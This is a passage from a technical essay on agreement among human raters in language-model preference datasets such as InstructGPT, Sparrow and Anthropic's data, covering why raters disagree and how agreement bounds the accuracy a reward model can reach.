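| Anthropic, researchers and raters: 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Sparrow, raters: 67% | 33% | 0.51 |
| Summarisation, raters and researchers: 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| WebGPT, raters: 73% | 50% | 0.46 |

The figures in the InstructGPT rows also rest on the assumption that OpenAI counted pairs, and no row is adjusted for differences in how ties were treated or how difficult the comparisons were.

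InstructGPT's 0.45 is almost the same as the alpha of 0.44 that DeepMind reported for Sparrow, but Ouyang and colleagues called their agreement "quite high" and Glaese and colleagues called theirs "fairly low". Readers who relied on these descriptions would greatly overestimate the difference in agreement between the two groups of raters.

But the match is partly a coincidence, because with three equally likely options Sparrow's 67% would correspond to 0.51 rather than the published 0.44. If 67% and 0.44 describe the same judgements, chance agreement must have been 1 − 0.33/0.56, or 41%. This could happen if labelers chose one option about 56% of the time and each of the others 22% of the time.

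One possible explanation is that DeepMind recorded which model raters chose, and they chose one model more often than the others. If it had instead recorded the response's position on the screen, and the order was shuffled, raters would have chosen each position about a third of the time. DeepMind may also have treated ties differently in the two calculations.

Alpha can differ greatly depending on whether the data record the preferred model or its position. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Suppose two raters each prefer InstructGPT on 85% of prompts, independently of each other. They will agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of comparisons. If the data record the model, the agreement expected by chance is also 74.5%, so alpha is 0. If the data record the shuffled position, the agreement expected by chance is 50%, so alpha is 0.49.

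Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Raters can't see which model wrote a response, so they have to read the text to pick InstructGPT so consistently. Agreement calculated from the recorded position reflects this consistency. If the model is recorded instead, the result shows only whether raters agree about which prompts are exceptions to the general preference. The position-based result is usually more relevant for a dataset that will train a reward model, because the reward model also has to recognise the better response from the text.

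Sparrow's figure can also be converted to percentage agreement on a choice between two options. If both options are equally likely, an alpha of 0.44 corresponds to 72% agreement and 0.51 to about 75%.

The formula for choosing among several responses, given earlier for reward models, gives a similar answer. Suppose raters choose the best of three responses 81% of the time and each of the other two 9.5% of the time. Two raters will then agree 0.81² + 2 × 0.095², or 67%, of the time. If they compared the best response with just one of the others, they would choose the best 0.81/(0.81 + 0.095), or 89.5%, of the time and agree 81% of the time. They would agree 50% of the time when comparing the other two responses with each other. The average agreement over the three pairs is 71%.

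Sparrow's raters were probably about as consistent as InstructGPT's training raters. If all the figures were converted to a two-option scale, a reasonable estimate for Sparrow would be 70–75%, but DeepMind didn't report such a figure. Anthropic's result would still be much lower.

None of these figures would meet a common standard for reliability. *Empathic Conversations* (2022), in a discussion of crowd workers' judgements of empathy, describes a rule of thumb that an alpha above 0.8 is satisfactory and one above 0.667 allows tentative conclusions. With two equally likely options, raters would have to agree 90% of the time to reach 0.8 and 83% to reach 0.667. But the paper also calls relying on fixed thresholds a common error, and notes that researchers have repeatedly advised against using these two for every study.

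The thresholds would be a poor test of preference data. They make sense when anyone who has learned the instructions should give the same answer, but careful raters can disagree about two equally good responses without either making a mistake. A project could also reach 0.8 by comparing good responses only with terrible ones, but the reward model would then learn little about choosing between good ones.

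### Why the unscreened labelers agreed more

OpenAI screened its training labelers partly by their agreement with researchers. The held-out labelers took no screening test, but their rate of agreement with each other was 4.7 percentage points higher than the training labelers' rate. If the published margins are right, the 95% margin on this difference is about two points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance would become plausible if correlation between pairs from the same prompt made the real margins more than twice as wide.

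Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so any explanation is conjecture. The most likely one is that the two groups judged different material. Held-out labelers produced no training data, and their known task was to evaluate finished models, which included comparing InstructGPT with much weaker models. Most of the training comparisons were between responses from OpenAI's supervised models, which had learned to imitate responses written by people. Those responses were probably closer in quality. The summarisation project found differences of 15 points between easy and hard comparisons, so a modest difference in difficulty would be enough to explain the gap.

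The two groups may also have worked under different instructions, since OpenAI changed the order of priorities between training and the final evaluations. If so, the instructions could account for some of the gap, because an invented fact is often easier to identify than the more helpful of two answers. Ouyang and colleagues don't say which instructions applied to either figure.

Screening may also do less for agreement among raters than one would expect. Suppose each rater matches the researchers with probability p on a two-way comparison, independently of the other raters. Two raters choose the same response if both match the researchers or both differ from them, which has a probability of

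p² + (1 − p)².

If two raters each match the researchers on 75% of comparisons, OpenAI's cutoff, and their choices are otherwise independent, they agree with each other on only 62.5%. To agree with each other on 72.6%, they would each have to match the researchers 84% of the time. Raters' choices aren't actually independent, because many people find the same comparisons hard and are drawn to the same mistakes. But the example shows that passing a test of agreement with researchers doesn't guarantee high agreement with other raters.

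Unscreened labelers might agree with each other more often because they judge less carefully. If most of them preferred the longer response when in doubt, they would often choose the same one, while raters who weighed accuracy against clarity might choose differently. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but if it did, the 77.3% agreement rate would not by itself indicate better labels.

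If OpenAI's screening for people sensitive to the concerns of different groups lowered agreement only on sensitive topics, it could explain only a small part of the gap. Sensitive content appeared in 6.9% of training prompts, so agreement on those prompts would have to be 68 points lower to reduce overall agreement by 4.7 points. Starting from 77%, that would leave about 9% agreement, far below what people would achieve by guessing.

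The groups may also have differed in size or background. OpenAI recruited both from the same suppliers, but Ouyang and colleagues don't say how many held-out labelers there were. If a few people from one supplier did most of the labeling, the figure might reflect their similarity more than the effect of skipping the test.

Researchers would need to give screened and unscreened labelers the same comparisons and instructions to test whether screening helped. They would also need a measure of quality other than agreement, such as the judgement of experts who had more time. The published figures show only that high agreement is possible without a screening test.

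### Agreement in recent work and what to report

Agreement hasn't obviously improved since 2022. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, the 2026 study of research reports discussed above, experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons. If these were two-way comparisons with equally likely options, the figure corrected for chance would be 0.43, close to InstructGPT's 0.45. The experts may still have been better labelers than OpenAI's contractors, because long research reports are harder to judge than most of InstructGPT's responses, and newer models make fewer obvious mistakes that would settle the choice.

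*Safe RLHF* found in 2023 that asking separate questions about helpfulness and safety can raise agreement, but its raters still agreed on fewer than 70% of comparisons for either question. These examples, from only two projects, can't establish a trend, but they suggest that agreement of around 70% is still normal when people compare language model responses.

Some recent studies report a chance-corrected measure as well as percentage agreement. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) gives both average agreement and Krippendorff's alpha for raters who judged whether a model showed certain humanlike behaviours. For relatability, raters agreed 61.44% of the time, but alpha was only 0.201. These were yes-or-no judgements rather than preferences, but the result shows that percentage agreement in the low 60s may be weak after correcting for chance.

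Even a chance-corrected figure is ambiguous unless researchers say how they calculated it. *Empathic Conversations* reports averages of alphas calculated within each conversation, and these are lower than alpha across the whole dataset. This is probably because answers vary less within a conversation, so more of the agreement is attributed to chance. Anthropic's comparisons were also collected in conversations, so averaging this way could have made its agreement look even worse.

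Agreement figures also depend on what counts as a match. *Essential-Web v1.0* let language models give a web page one or two labels and counted two answers as a match if they shared any label. This makes chance matches more likely, and the paper's correction for chance agreement accounts for that. A preference project that lets raters choose several acceptable responses would have to make the same adjustment.

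For readers to interpret an agreement figure, a preference dataset should come with at least the following information:

- who the judges were, how many there were, and whether they had discussed similar cases with researchers
- the instructions they followed and the number of responses they saw
- which models wrote the responses, and how the project selected them
- the number of ties and weak preferences, and how the calculation treated them
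- the number of prompts as well as the number of pairs, with a margin of error that takes account of pairs from the same prompt
- raw agreement, chance-corrected agreement, and the chance rate used for the correction
- separate figures for easy and hard comparisons, such as pairs from different models and pairs from the same model

Publishing the repeated judgements themselves, with an anonymous number for each rater, would be better still. Other researchers could then handle ties in their own way or check whether one rater caused much of the disagreement. Meta's Community Alignment dataset has enough repeated judgements for this kind of analysis, with at least ten for many of its prompts.

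With ten raters, one can calculate agreement on each prompt as the share of the 45 possible pairs of raters who chose the same response. Suppose five raters choose response A, three choose B, and C and D get one vote each. Ten pairs agree on A and three agree on B, so agreement is 13/45, or 29%. This is only slightly above the 25% expected by chance if all four responses were equally likely, even though A clearly got the most votes. A single overall percentage would not show such low agreement, because it averages these prompts with easier ones.

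Projects that can't collect ten judgements per prompt can still measure overall agreement with a small number of repeat judgements. If raters agree about 73% of the time, roughly 840 independent comparisons, each judged by two raters, would give a margin of error of three percentage points. For a dataset the size of InstructGPT's, a second rater would need to compare one pair of responses for about 2.5% of the prompts.

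## Finding out why raters disagree

Having two people judge the same comparison shows a project how often its raters disagree, but not why. The reason matters because a rater who misread the question should get a chance to correct the label, but there is nothing to correct if the rater just has unusual taste in poetry.

### Four causes and their remedies

Some disagreements come from careless or mistaken judgements. In one of Anthropic's comparisons, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. One response recommends a dog bed, a throw pillow and toys, but the rater chose the other, which recommends talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) presents the rejected response as plainly better. Mistakes like this can be fixed by having someone check the label and correct it, though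 this rater may have chosen the absurd answer because they enjoyed it.

In other pairs, the two responses are about equally good. When a user asks when Black Friday sales start, one response is that it depends on the business and the other is that they generally don't start until November. Both are true, but neither is much help. Raters can report this with a tie button or a scale for the strength of their preference. If they were forced to choose, taking the majority vote would turn a tiny or accidental lead into a firm preference. Deleting the pair would lose the information that the two responses deserve similar scores.

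Raters can disagree because the prompt is ambiguous. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduces itself as a server and describes its strengths, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. The best remedy is to ask whoever wrote the prompt what they meant. If that's impossible, raters can mark the prompt as unclear. A majority vote would hide the less popular reading, along with the evidence that the model should perhaps have asked for clarification.

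Ambiguous instructions have a similar effect. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes each choice as an act of interpretation, in which the rater must decide which of several vague principles comes first. One pair of summaries from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project split seven raters 4–3. In the Reddit post, a bride feared she would cry while shopping for a dress with her future mother-in-law. Summary A covered more of the post but wrongly stated that she had doubts about trying on dresses. Summary B was accurate but left out most of her worries. OpenAI told raters to put capturing the essence of a post above accuracy, but also that there were no hard and fast rules for trading them off. If the researchers had a particular trade-off in mind, it would make sense to write a clearer rule and then relabel.

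If the project had no intended answer in mind, the disagreement is useful information about the raters' different priorities. Many disagreements are about taste. One pair in Anthropic's data offers a visitor to San Diego either the zoo and an attraction for Lego fans, or shopping and craft beer. Others are about values. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Which answer a rater prefers depends on how they rank accuracy, referral to experts and reassurance. For such pairs, a project should keep every rater's choice and record who made it. Majority voting would erase the minority's view, and so would training raters until they all agreed. Some methods for training models can use the full split of votes.

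### What discussion did in the 2020 study

In the summarisation project, the researchers' agreement with one another fell from about 80% on the easiest comparisons to 65% on the hardest. Much of that drop must be because the summaries were closer in quality, but the extra disagreement wasn't necessarily random. A preference for brevity makes no difference when one summary is terrible, but it can decide the choice between two good ones.

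Stiennon and colleagues also report that researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion could have corrected errors, or one researcher could have simply persuaded the other. Stiennon and colleagues don't say how many comparisons the researchers discussed, how they picked them or how often they had agreed beforehand. They also had no answer key to check the judgments against.

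The agreement rate alone can't show why raters disagree. Suppose each of 100 comparisons has a right answer, and two raters each find it 80% of the time, independently. Both will be right on 64 comparisons and both wrong on four, so they agree on 68. They then discuss the other 32 until they agree.

| How they settle the 32 disagreements | Final agreement | Correct joint answers |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer always wins | 100% | 96% |
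| The more confident person wins, and confidence is unrelated to being right | 100% | 80% |

Under the second pattern, discussion removes all the disagreement and the answers are no better than one judge's alone.

Discussion probably corrected some errors in the 2020 project, because anyone can check a summary against a short post. In the wedding example, rereading the post would show whether the bride had doubts about trying on dresses, but not how much an error about this should count against the summary. The researchers also discussed disagreements before writing the raters' instructions, so some of their agreement may come from a standard they worked out together, rather than from correcting errors or simply persuading one another.

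A better test would have the judges record private answers before they talk, then show the disputed pairs to a new panel. If discussion corrects errors, the answers that judges change should move towards the panel's. If the same person wins most of the arguments whatever the panel thinks, persuasion is the more likely explanation. The panel would help only with questions that have a right answer, because a majority vote can't show that someone's taste is mistaken.

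### Audits of Anthropic's data

Anthropic released its comparisons publicly, so outsiders have been able to look for the causes of unreliable labels. Yeh and colleagues scored both responses in each comparison with eight reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. For 7% of the comparisons, none of the models agreed with the human label, and for another 19%, only one to three did. These two groups together made up 39% of the red-teaming comparisons and 21% of the helpfulness ones.

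Three members of the researchers' laboratory then judged 160 pairs again and explained their answers. They could choose a response or answer that both were good or both were bad. A majority preferred the rejected response in about a quarter of the pairs and found both bad in another quarter. These shares don't apply to the whole dataset because the researchers drew 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement with the reward models. Pairs whose labels all eight models disagreed with made up a quarter of the sample but only 7% of the data.

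The causes were very different for different kinds of problem:

| Cause | Reviewers and all eight models opposed the label | Reviewers found both responses bad | Reviewers disagreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original rater | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
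| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Subjective questions, criteria and thresholds account for 94% of the disagreements between the reviewers. Ordinary raters would probably make more mistakes than these reviewers, who knew the dataset well and had to explain every answer.

The table also gives a rough upper limit on errors among the labels that all eight models rejected. Even if reviewers had opposed every one of those labels, mistakes would make up 64% of that 7%, or less than 5% of the dataset. This test will have missed other mistakes, but the figure gives no reason to think that mistakes explain most of the 37% disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and raters.

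Yeh and colleagues handled each cause of disagreement differently. They reversed the labels that contradicted all eight models, kept the comparisons where people's preferences differed, and removed the red-teaming pairs with low agreement, where both responses were often bad. On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged a model trained on the cleaned data to be as good as or better than one trained on the original data.

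Two of these steps, reversing labels and removing bad pairs, could erase information. The table suggests that at least a third of the reversed labels were probably not clear mistakes, and some may have recorded a preference that the eight models don't capture. Removing pairs in which both responses are bad also discards any difference between the two responses. One response to a would-be burglar may be less dangerous than the other, and Dai and colleagues' *Safe RLHF* experiments suggested that comparisons between two unsafe responses can help improve a policy. GPT-4o's evaluation doesn't rule out these losses, since its preferences may be much the same as those of the reward models.

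Pairs with two bad responses are common in the red-teaming data. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read a random sample of 4,200 responses labeled the more harmless of a pair in Anthropic's data. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to perform, for instance by repeating the question or not understanding it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

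The labels in this 43.7% aren't necessarily wrong, because raters had to say which response was worse, and the other one could also be harmful. Anthropic's procedure made two harmful responses more likely, because conversations continued from the worse response. Raters also had no definition of harm. Some asked the model about violent crimes, and one asked what it would write with alphabet soup. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that severity labels would help, since the dataset gives both kinds of conversation equal weight.

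Smaller checks found other faults. For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three people checked 50 examples from a filtered part of Anthropic's data, and over 40% of the chosen answers were incorrect. The rejected answers may have been worse, so this too is a fault in the options more than in the choice. The same paper points to a remedy used for Meta's Llama models, whose raters could write their own answer when neither response was satisfactory. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) reports pairs in which the two responses are identical or one is empty. A preference between identical responses is meaningless, and software can find and delete such pairs automatically.

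Buyl and colleagues looked for the principles behind raters' choices in Anthropic's data and a second safety dataset. They found that raters had much discretion and often used it arbitrarily, going against the principles that should have guided them. Some choices that looked arbitrary may have followed a principle missing from the researchers' list. Still, their method can find odd labels without repeated judgements.

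### Disagreement in datasets with several labels

Anthropic's data mostly has one label per pair, so auditors have to collect second labels themselves. Zhang and colleagues instead obtained the individual judgements behind two newer datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the difference between the scores served as the preference. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving aside pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference.

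The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
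| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because many disagreements had more than one cause. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than rater error. Errors in a response were a factor in at most a quarter of cases, and even then a rater might have noticed the error but considered it minor.

The researchers' conclusion is convincing for the disagreements they studied, but two features of their method favour it. First, they left out pairs with only slight preferences, which removed many near-ties. Second, they inferred the causes from the text, so they could identify a difference in length as a possible cause, but not that a rater was tired and skipped the second half of a response. When three of the researchers sorted the same examples, they agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref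 and 0.62 for HelpSteer2).

### How to diagnose the cause

Projects that collect their own labels can do better than inferring causes afterwards. Each cause should leave a somewhat different pattern:

| Cause | Same rater judges again | Several raters judge | Raters give reasons | Groups of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless mistake | Answer usually changes | Most oppose the label | The rater withdraws it or can't defend it | No clear pattern |
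| Nearly equal responses | Answer often changes | Even split, weak preferences | Minor points | No clear pattern |
| Ambiguous prompt or instruction | Answer may stay the same | Split, sometimes with strong preferences | Raters describe different tasks | Groups may read it differently |
| Taste or values | Answer usually stays the same | Split, often with strong preferences | Raters see the same facts but weigh them differently | Groups may differ |

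Having raters repeat a comparison measures how much of the disagreement comes from individual raters being inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 59% (17 of 29) where their original preference had been slight and 74% in the other 46 cases. These numbers are small, but they suggest that many weak preferences change within days.

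A project should compare this self-agreement with agreement between different people on the same items. If raters agreed with themselves 68% of the time and with each other 68% of the time, their own inconsistency could fully explain the disagreement. If they agreed with themselves 90% of the time but with each other only 68%, most of the disagreement would come from stable differences between people.

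Ghafouri and colleagues found extreme inconsistencies in PRISM, where people score single responses from 0 to 100. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The researchers classified 25 of 44 such cases as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They had selected all 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so these shares apply only to inconsistent ratings.

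Repeated comparisons don't reveal every kind of error. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent even if the project meant something else, and so will one with a firmly held false belief. Raters may also be consistent because they remember their earlier answer or always favour the response on the left. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) addresses these last two problems by repeating pairs after a long delay with the order reversed. It also includes pairs of identical responses to catch raters who aren't reading.

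Collecting several labels per pair shows whether disagreement is spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in some of them. OpenAI had most InstructGPT comparisons labelled only once, and the published agreement rate of 72.6% is consistent with either pattern. If the rate refers to pairs, raters might split 84 to 16 on every pair, or they might all agree on 45% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Two raters per pair would agree about 72.6% of the time in both cases. With ten raters per pair, about 17% of pairs would be unanimous in the first case and 45% in the second.

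In the 2020 project, taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A majority vote would not have helped if raters had chosen at random on the disputed pairs, and it would have raised agreement to about 78% if every pair had split by the same uneven proportion. This suggests that raters tended to favour one summary in many of the disputed pairs, but the minority could have been careless or could have had different priorities.

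How strongly raters prefer a response helps separate near-ties from real conflicts. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other, so these pairs are unlikely to be near-ties.

Asking raters for their reasons can show that an apparent mistake was a sound judgment. In the summarisation project, raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the summary that came with it. The researchers suspected an error, but when they looked at 20 of the 143 cases where the preference was especially strong, the raters' explanations made sense. Thirteen of the 20 summaries left out a key point, often because their writers expected readers to have seen the headline, and ten added information that wasn't in the article. Without the explanations, the researchers might have changed good labels. But people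 can also invent a reason for a careless choice, so reasons work best alongside repeated comparisons.

Finally, a project can compare agreement within and between groups. Suppose half the raters are beginners, 90% of whom prefer response A, and half are experts, 30% of whom do. Two beginners agree 82% of the time, two experts 58%, and a beginner and an expert 34%. Agreement across all pairs is 52%, the same as if every rater had a 60% chance of choosing A. Judged by that overall figure alone, the raters would seem to choose almost at random, even though the two groups tend to prefer different responses.

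A gap like this might mean that the experts value precision more, or that they understood a technical term the beginners misread. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, because groups can use the same word for different things. If the experts and beginners interpreted the criteria differently, the instructions need fixing before anyone treats the gap as a difference in values.

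## Calculating the accuracy ceiling from the agreement rate

If seven in ten raters prefer response A, a reward model that has learned this perfectly will predict A and still be wrong about the other three. The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach when predicting single labels from a given group of raters. This ceiling can be more than ten points above the agreement rate, though people often assume the two are equal. For example, 73% agreement does not rule out a reward model with 80% accuracy.

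### Two bounds on the ceiling

Suppose a share p of raters prefers response A to response B. Two randomly chosen raters both pick A with probability p² and both pick B with probability (1 − p)², so the probability that they agree is

p² + (1 − p)².

A model can do no better than to predict the more popular response every time. It is then right with probability

max(p, 1 − p).

| Share of raters who prefer the more popular response | Two raters agree | The best model is right |
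|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If raters lean one way without being unanimous, a model that always picks the more popular response matches a rater's choice more often than a second rater does. Two raters can differ because either of them made the less popular choice, while the model and a rater differ only when the rater did.

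Let c be the share who prefer the more popular response and a the probability that two raters agree on the pair. Then a = 1 − 2c(1 − c), and solving for c gives

c = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Researchers rarely know the agreement rate *a* for each pair, only its average over the dataset, *A*. The accuracy ceiling is the average of *c*. It can't be lower than *A*, because *c* − *a* = (1 − *c*)(2*c* − 1), which is never negative when *c* is between 0.5 and 1. The ceiling equals *A* only if labelers are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair.

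The upper bound comes from the shape of the formula for c, which rises steeply just above 50% agreement and then flattens. Because of this bend, a mixture of easy and hard pairs has a lower average c than a dataset in which every pair has the same agreement A. Together, the bounds are

A ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

Cover and Hart had already proved the same inequality for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. With unlimited data, the two examples are practically identical, so the copied label is like a second rater's answer to the same question. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) lists this inequality among the standard ways to estimate the lowest achievable error. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses it to bound how accurately any attacker could identify the websites someone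 visits.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) gives a slightly looser bound that works for any number of options. The average annotator's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement, counting each annotator's agreement with themselves as 100%. For 40 raters who agree with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, the bound is 85.6%.

### InstructGPT's ceiling and its reward models

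The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's training raters is probably a pairwise rate. If so, the accuracy ceiling is between 72.6% and (1 + √0.452) / 2, or 83.6%. The published margin of 1.5 points on the agreement rate widens this range to 71.1% to 84.7%.

The ceiling is at the low end of its range if raters are unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. A perfect model would then get the unanimous 45% right and, by chance, half of the remaining 55%. The ceiling is at the high end if every pair is equally noisy, with 84% of raters preferring one response and 16% the other.

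Ouyang and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models by cross-validation. They divided their labelers into five groups and trained five reward models, each on the labels of four groups, then repeated this with three random seeds. The models correctly predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% of those made by labelers in the left-out group. All five groups came from the screened team, so they did not include the unscreened held-out labelers, who agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

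If pairs are either unanimous or evenly split, 72.4% is practically the ceiling. The reward model predicts nearly every unanimous pair correctly, and neither more data nor a larger model would help. If every pair instead splits 84 to 16, 72.4% is about 11 points below the ceiling. The reward model then scores the less popular response higher on one pair in six, and a better reward model could still help a lot. For the left-out groups, the shortfall is 3 points in the first case and 14 in the second.

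Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models, but found that 175-billion-parameter ones could potentially achieve a lower validation loss. This suggests that the smaller models had not learned everything they could from the labels, and so had not reached the ceiling. The evidence is weak, though, because a model can lower its loss by estimating the strength of a preference better without changing which response it scores higher.

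### Why it takes a fourth rater

Adding a third rater to each pair seems like an obvious way to find out which case is closer to the truth. With two options, it doesn't work. Among any three raters, at least two agree. If all three agree, all three possible pairings of raters match, and otherwise exactly one does. If U is the share of comparisons on which all three agree, then A = U + (1 − U)/3, which rearranges to

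U = 1 − 1.5(1 − A).

With 72.6% agreement, three raters will be unanimous on 58.9% of comparisons, however the noise is spread across pairs.

A fourth rater does help. If q stands for p(1 − p), the probability that two raters agree on a pair is 1 − 2q, the probability that three agree is 1 − 3q, and the probability that four agree is 1 − 4q + 2q². The average of q² depends on how much the noise varies between pairs, which the agreement rate doesn't measure. The table shows three patterns of noise that all produce 72.6% agreement.

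| How raters split on the pairs | Accuracy ceiling | Four raters split 4–0 | 3–1 | 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 to 16 on every pair | 83.6% | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Unanimous on 26% of pairs, 80 to 20 on 54%, evenly on 20% | 79.1% | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| Unanimous on 45% of pairs, evenly on 55% | 72.6% | 52% | 27% | 21% |

About 300 independent pairs with four labels each would usually be enough to distinguish the first pattern from the last. Distinguishing intermediate patterns would take more pairs. Four labels narrow the range for the ceiling but don't determine its exact value. A fifth rater makes the estimate more precise but, like the third, adds no new information about the pattern.

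The accuracy ceiling depends on the full distribution of votes, not just the share of unanimous pairs. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that raters took opposite sides on 45.64% of examples in MultiPref, a preference dataset with four judgements per pair. If neutral answers are ignored, that rate would be consistent with a ceiling of 86% if every pair were equally noisy, and 74% if raters in general would either all agree or divide evenly on each pair. The number of 2–2 splits would distinguish the two cases.

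The low end looks unlikely for InstructGPT because it requires that no pair splits raters unevenly, such as 70 to 30. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project also compared the majority choice of three raters with a researcher's choice, which is something like a fourth judgement. Taking the majority raised agreement almost as much as it would have if every pair had been equally noisy.

Ordinary differences in difficulty also barely lower the ceiling. Suppose half of a dataset had the 80% agreement found on that project's easiest comparisons and half had the 65% found on its hardest. If the noise was the same within each half, overall agreement would be 72.5% and the ceiling would be 83.1%, less than half a point below the upper bound. InstructGPT's ceiling is therefore probably nearer 80% than 73%, but confirming this would require repeated labels on its own comparisons.

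### What the calculation assumes

The bounds assume that every label is a random draw from the same pool of raters. InstructGPT's cross-validation suggests that this is only roughly true, because the reward models were 2.8 points less accurate on the left-out group than on the groups they were trained on (72.4%). Part of that gap may instead come from testing the models on comparisons they had already seen in training. Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether the comparisons behind the 72.4% were new, but they trained for only one pass through the data, which would have limited memorisation.

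Pools that a project recruits separately are likely to differ more. Each MultiPref comparison has two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two pools disagreed on between 2.5% and 29.8% of comparisons, depending on how disagreement is counted. A ceiling calculated from agreement among crowdworkers would not apply to a model that has to predict experts' labels.

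The raters must also judge each pair independently. If two people discuss a comparison before labelling it, their agreement will overstate how well a model could predict someone who had not heard the discussion. A rule that the researchers taught every rater does not cause this problem, because the model can learn it too.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the model isn't told who the rater is. Suppose half the raters always prefer the shorter response and half the longer one. Two raters will agree half the time, and a model given only the text can't do better than 50%, but a model also given the rater's identity could be right every time.

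This assumption is doubtful for Anthropic's data, because its raters wrote the user's side of the conversation and a few of them supplied most of the data. A large language model might identify a prolific rater's writing style and predict that person's rating habits. It could then exceed the ceiling calculated from agreement without predicting raters' general preferences any better. Nobody appears to have tested this on Anthropic's preference models.

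### Why Anthropic's 63% gives no ceiling

Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's 63% as agreement between annotators, although it measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. Putting it into the formula on that basis would give a ceiling between 63% and 75.5%, but the upper figure is meaningless.

If a share p of raters and a share s of researchers prefer response A, a rater and a researcher agree with probability

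ps + (1 − p)(1 − s).

The 63% agreement between raters and researchers on those 320 comparisons implies that the ceiling for predicting raters is between 63% and 100%. If a fraction p of raters and a fraction s of researchers prefer the first response in a pair, their expected agreement is ps + (1 − p)(1 − s). This can never exceed max(p, 1 − p), the best accuracy a model could achieve in predicting raters on that pair, so the ceiling is at least 63%. The ceiling would be 100% if the raters were unanimous on every pair, even if all the researchers preferred the other response on 37% of pairs and the same response on the rest.

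Bai and colleagues also compared both groups' labels with the choices of their largest preference model. The model had been trained to predict the crowdworkers' labels, and its choices matched those most often. More surprisingly, its choices matched the researchers' labels slightly more often than the crowdworkers' labels did.

A preference model can agree with researchers more often than raters do without understanding the researchers better than a person would. Suppose each pair has one response that both groups tend to prefer. If raters choose it 80% of the time and researchers choose it 72% of the time, the two groups agree on 0.80 × 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.28, or 63%, of comparisons. A preference model that picks the same response 85% of the time will agree with researchers on 65%. The model only has to pick the shared favourite more consistently than a single rater does, and learning from thousands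 of raters' choices helps by averaging out many individual errors.

Other automated judges show the same pattern. For *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images. They gave the same score 57.6% of the time on average, and their agreement averaged 0.531 on a measure that corrects for chance and counts large differences more heavily. On the same measure, an automated judge's agreement was between 0.532 and 0.581 with each person and 0.729 with their consensus. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) explains that a model trained to predict the average of two examiners' essay scores has a less noisy target than one examiner trying to match another. Agreement between examiners therefore tends to underestimate what a model can achieve, and by more when their scores are noisier.

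Bai and colleagues plot the accuracy of their preference models on the full test set but don't state it in the text. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time they multiplied the size of the model or the dataset by a given factor, up to their largest model of 52 billion parameters. A model close to its ceiling should gain less and less from each increase, so theirs was probably still some way below it.

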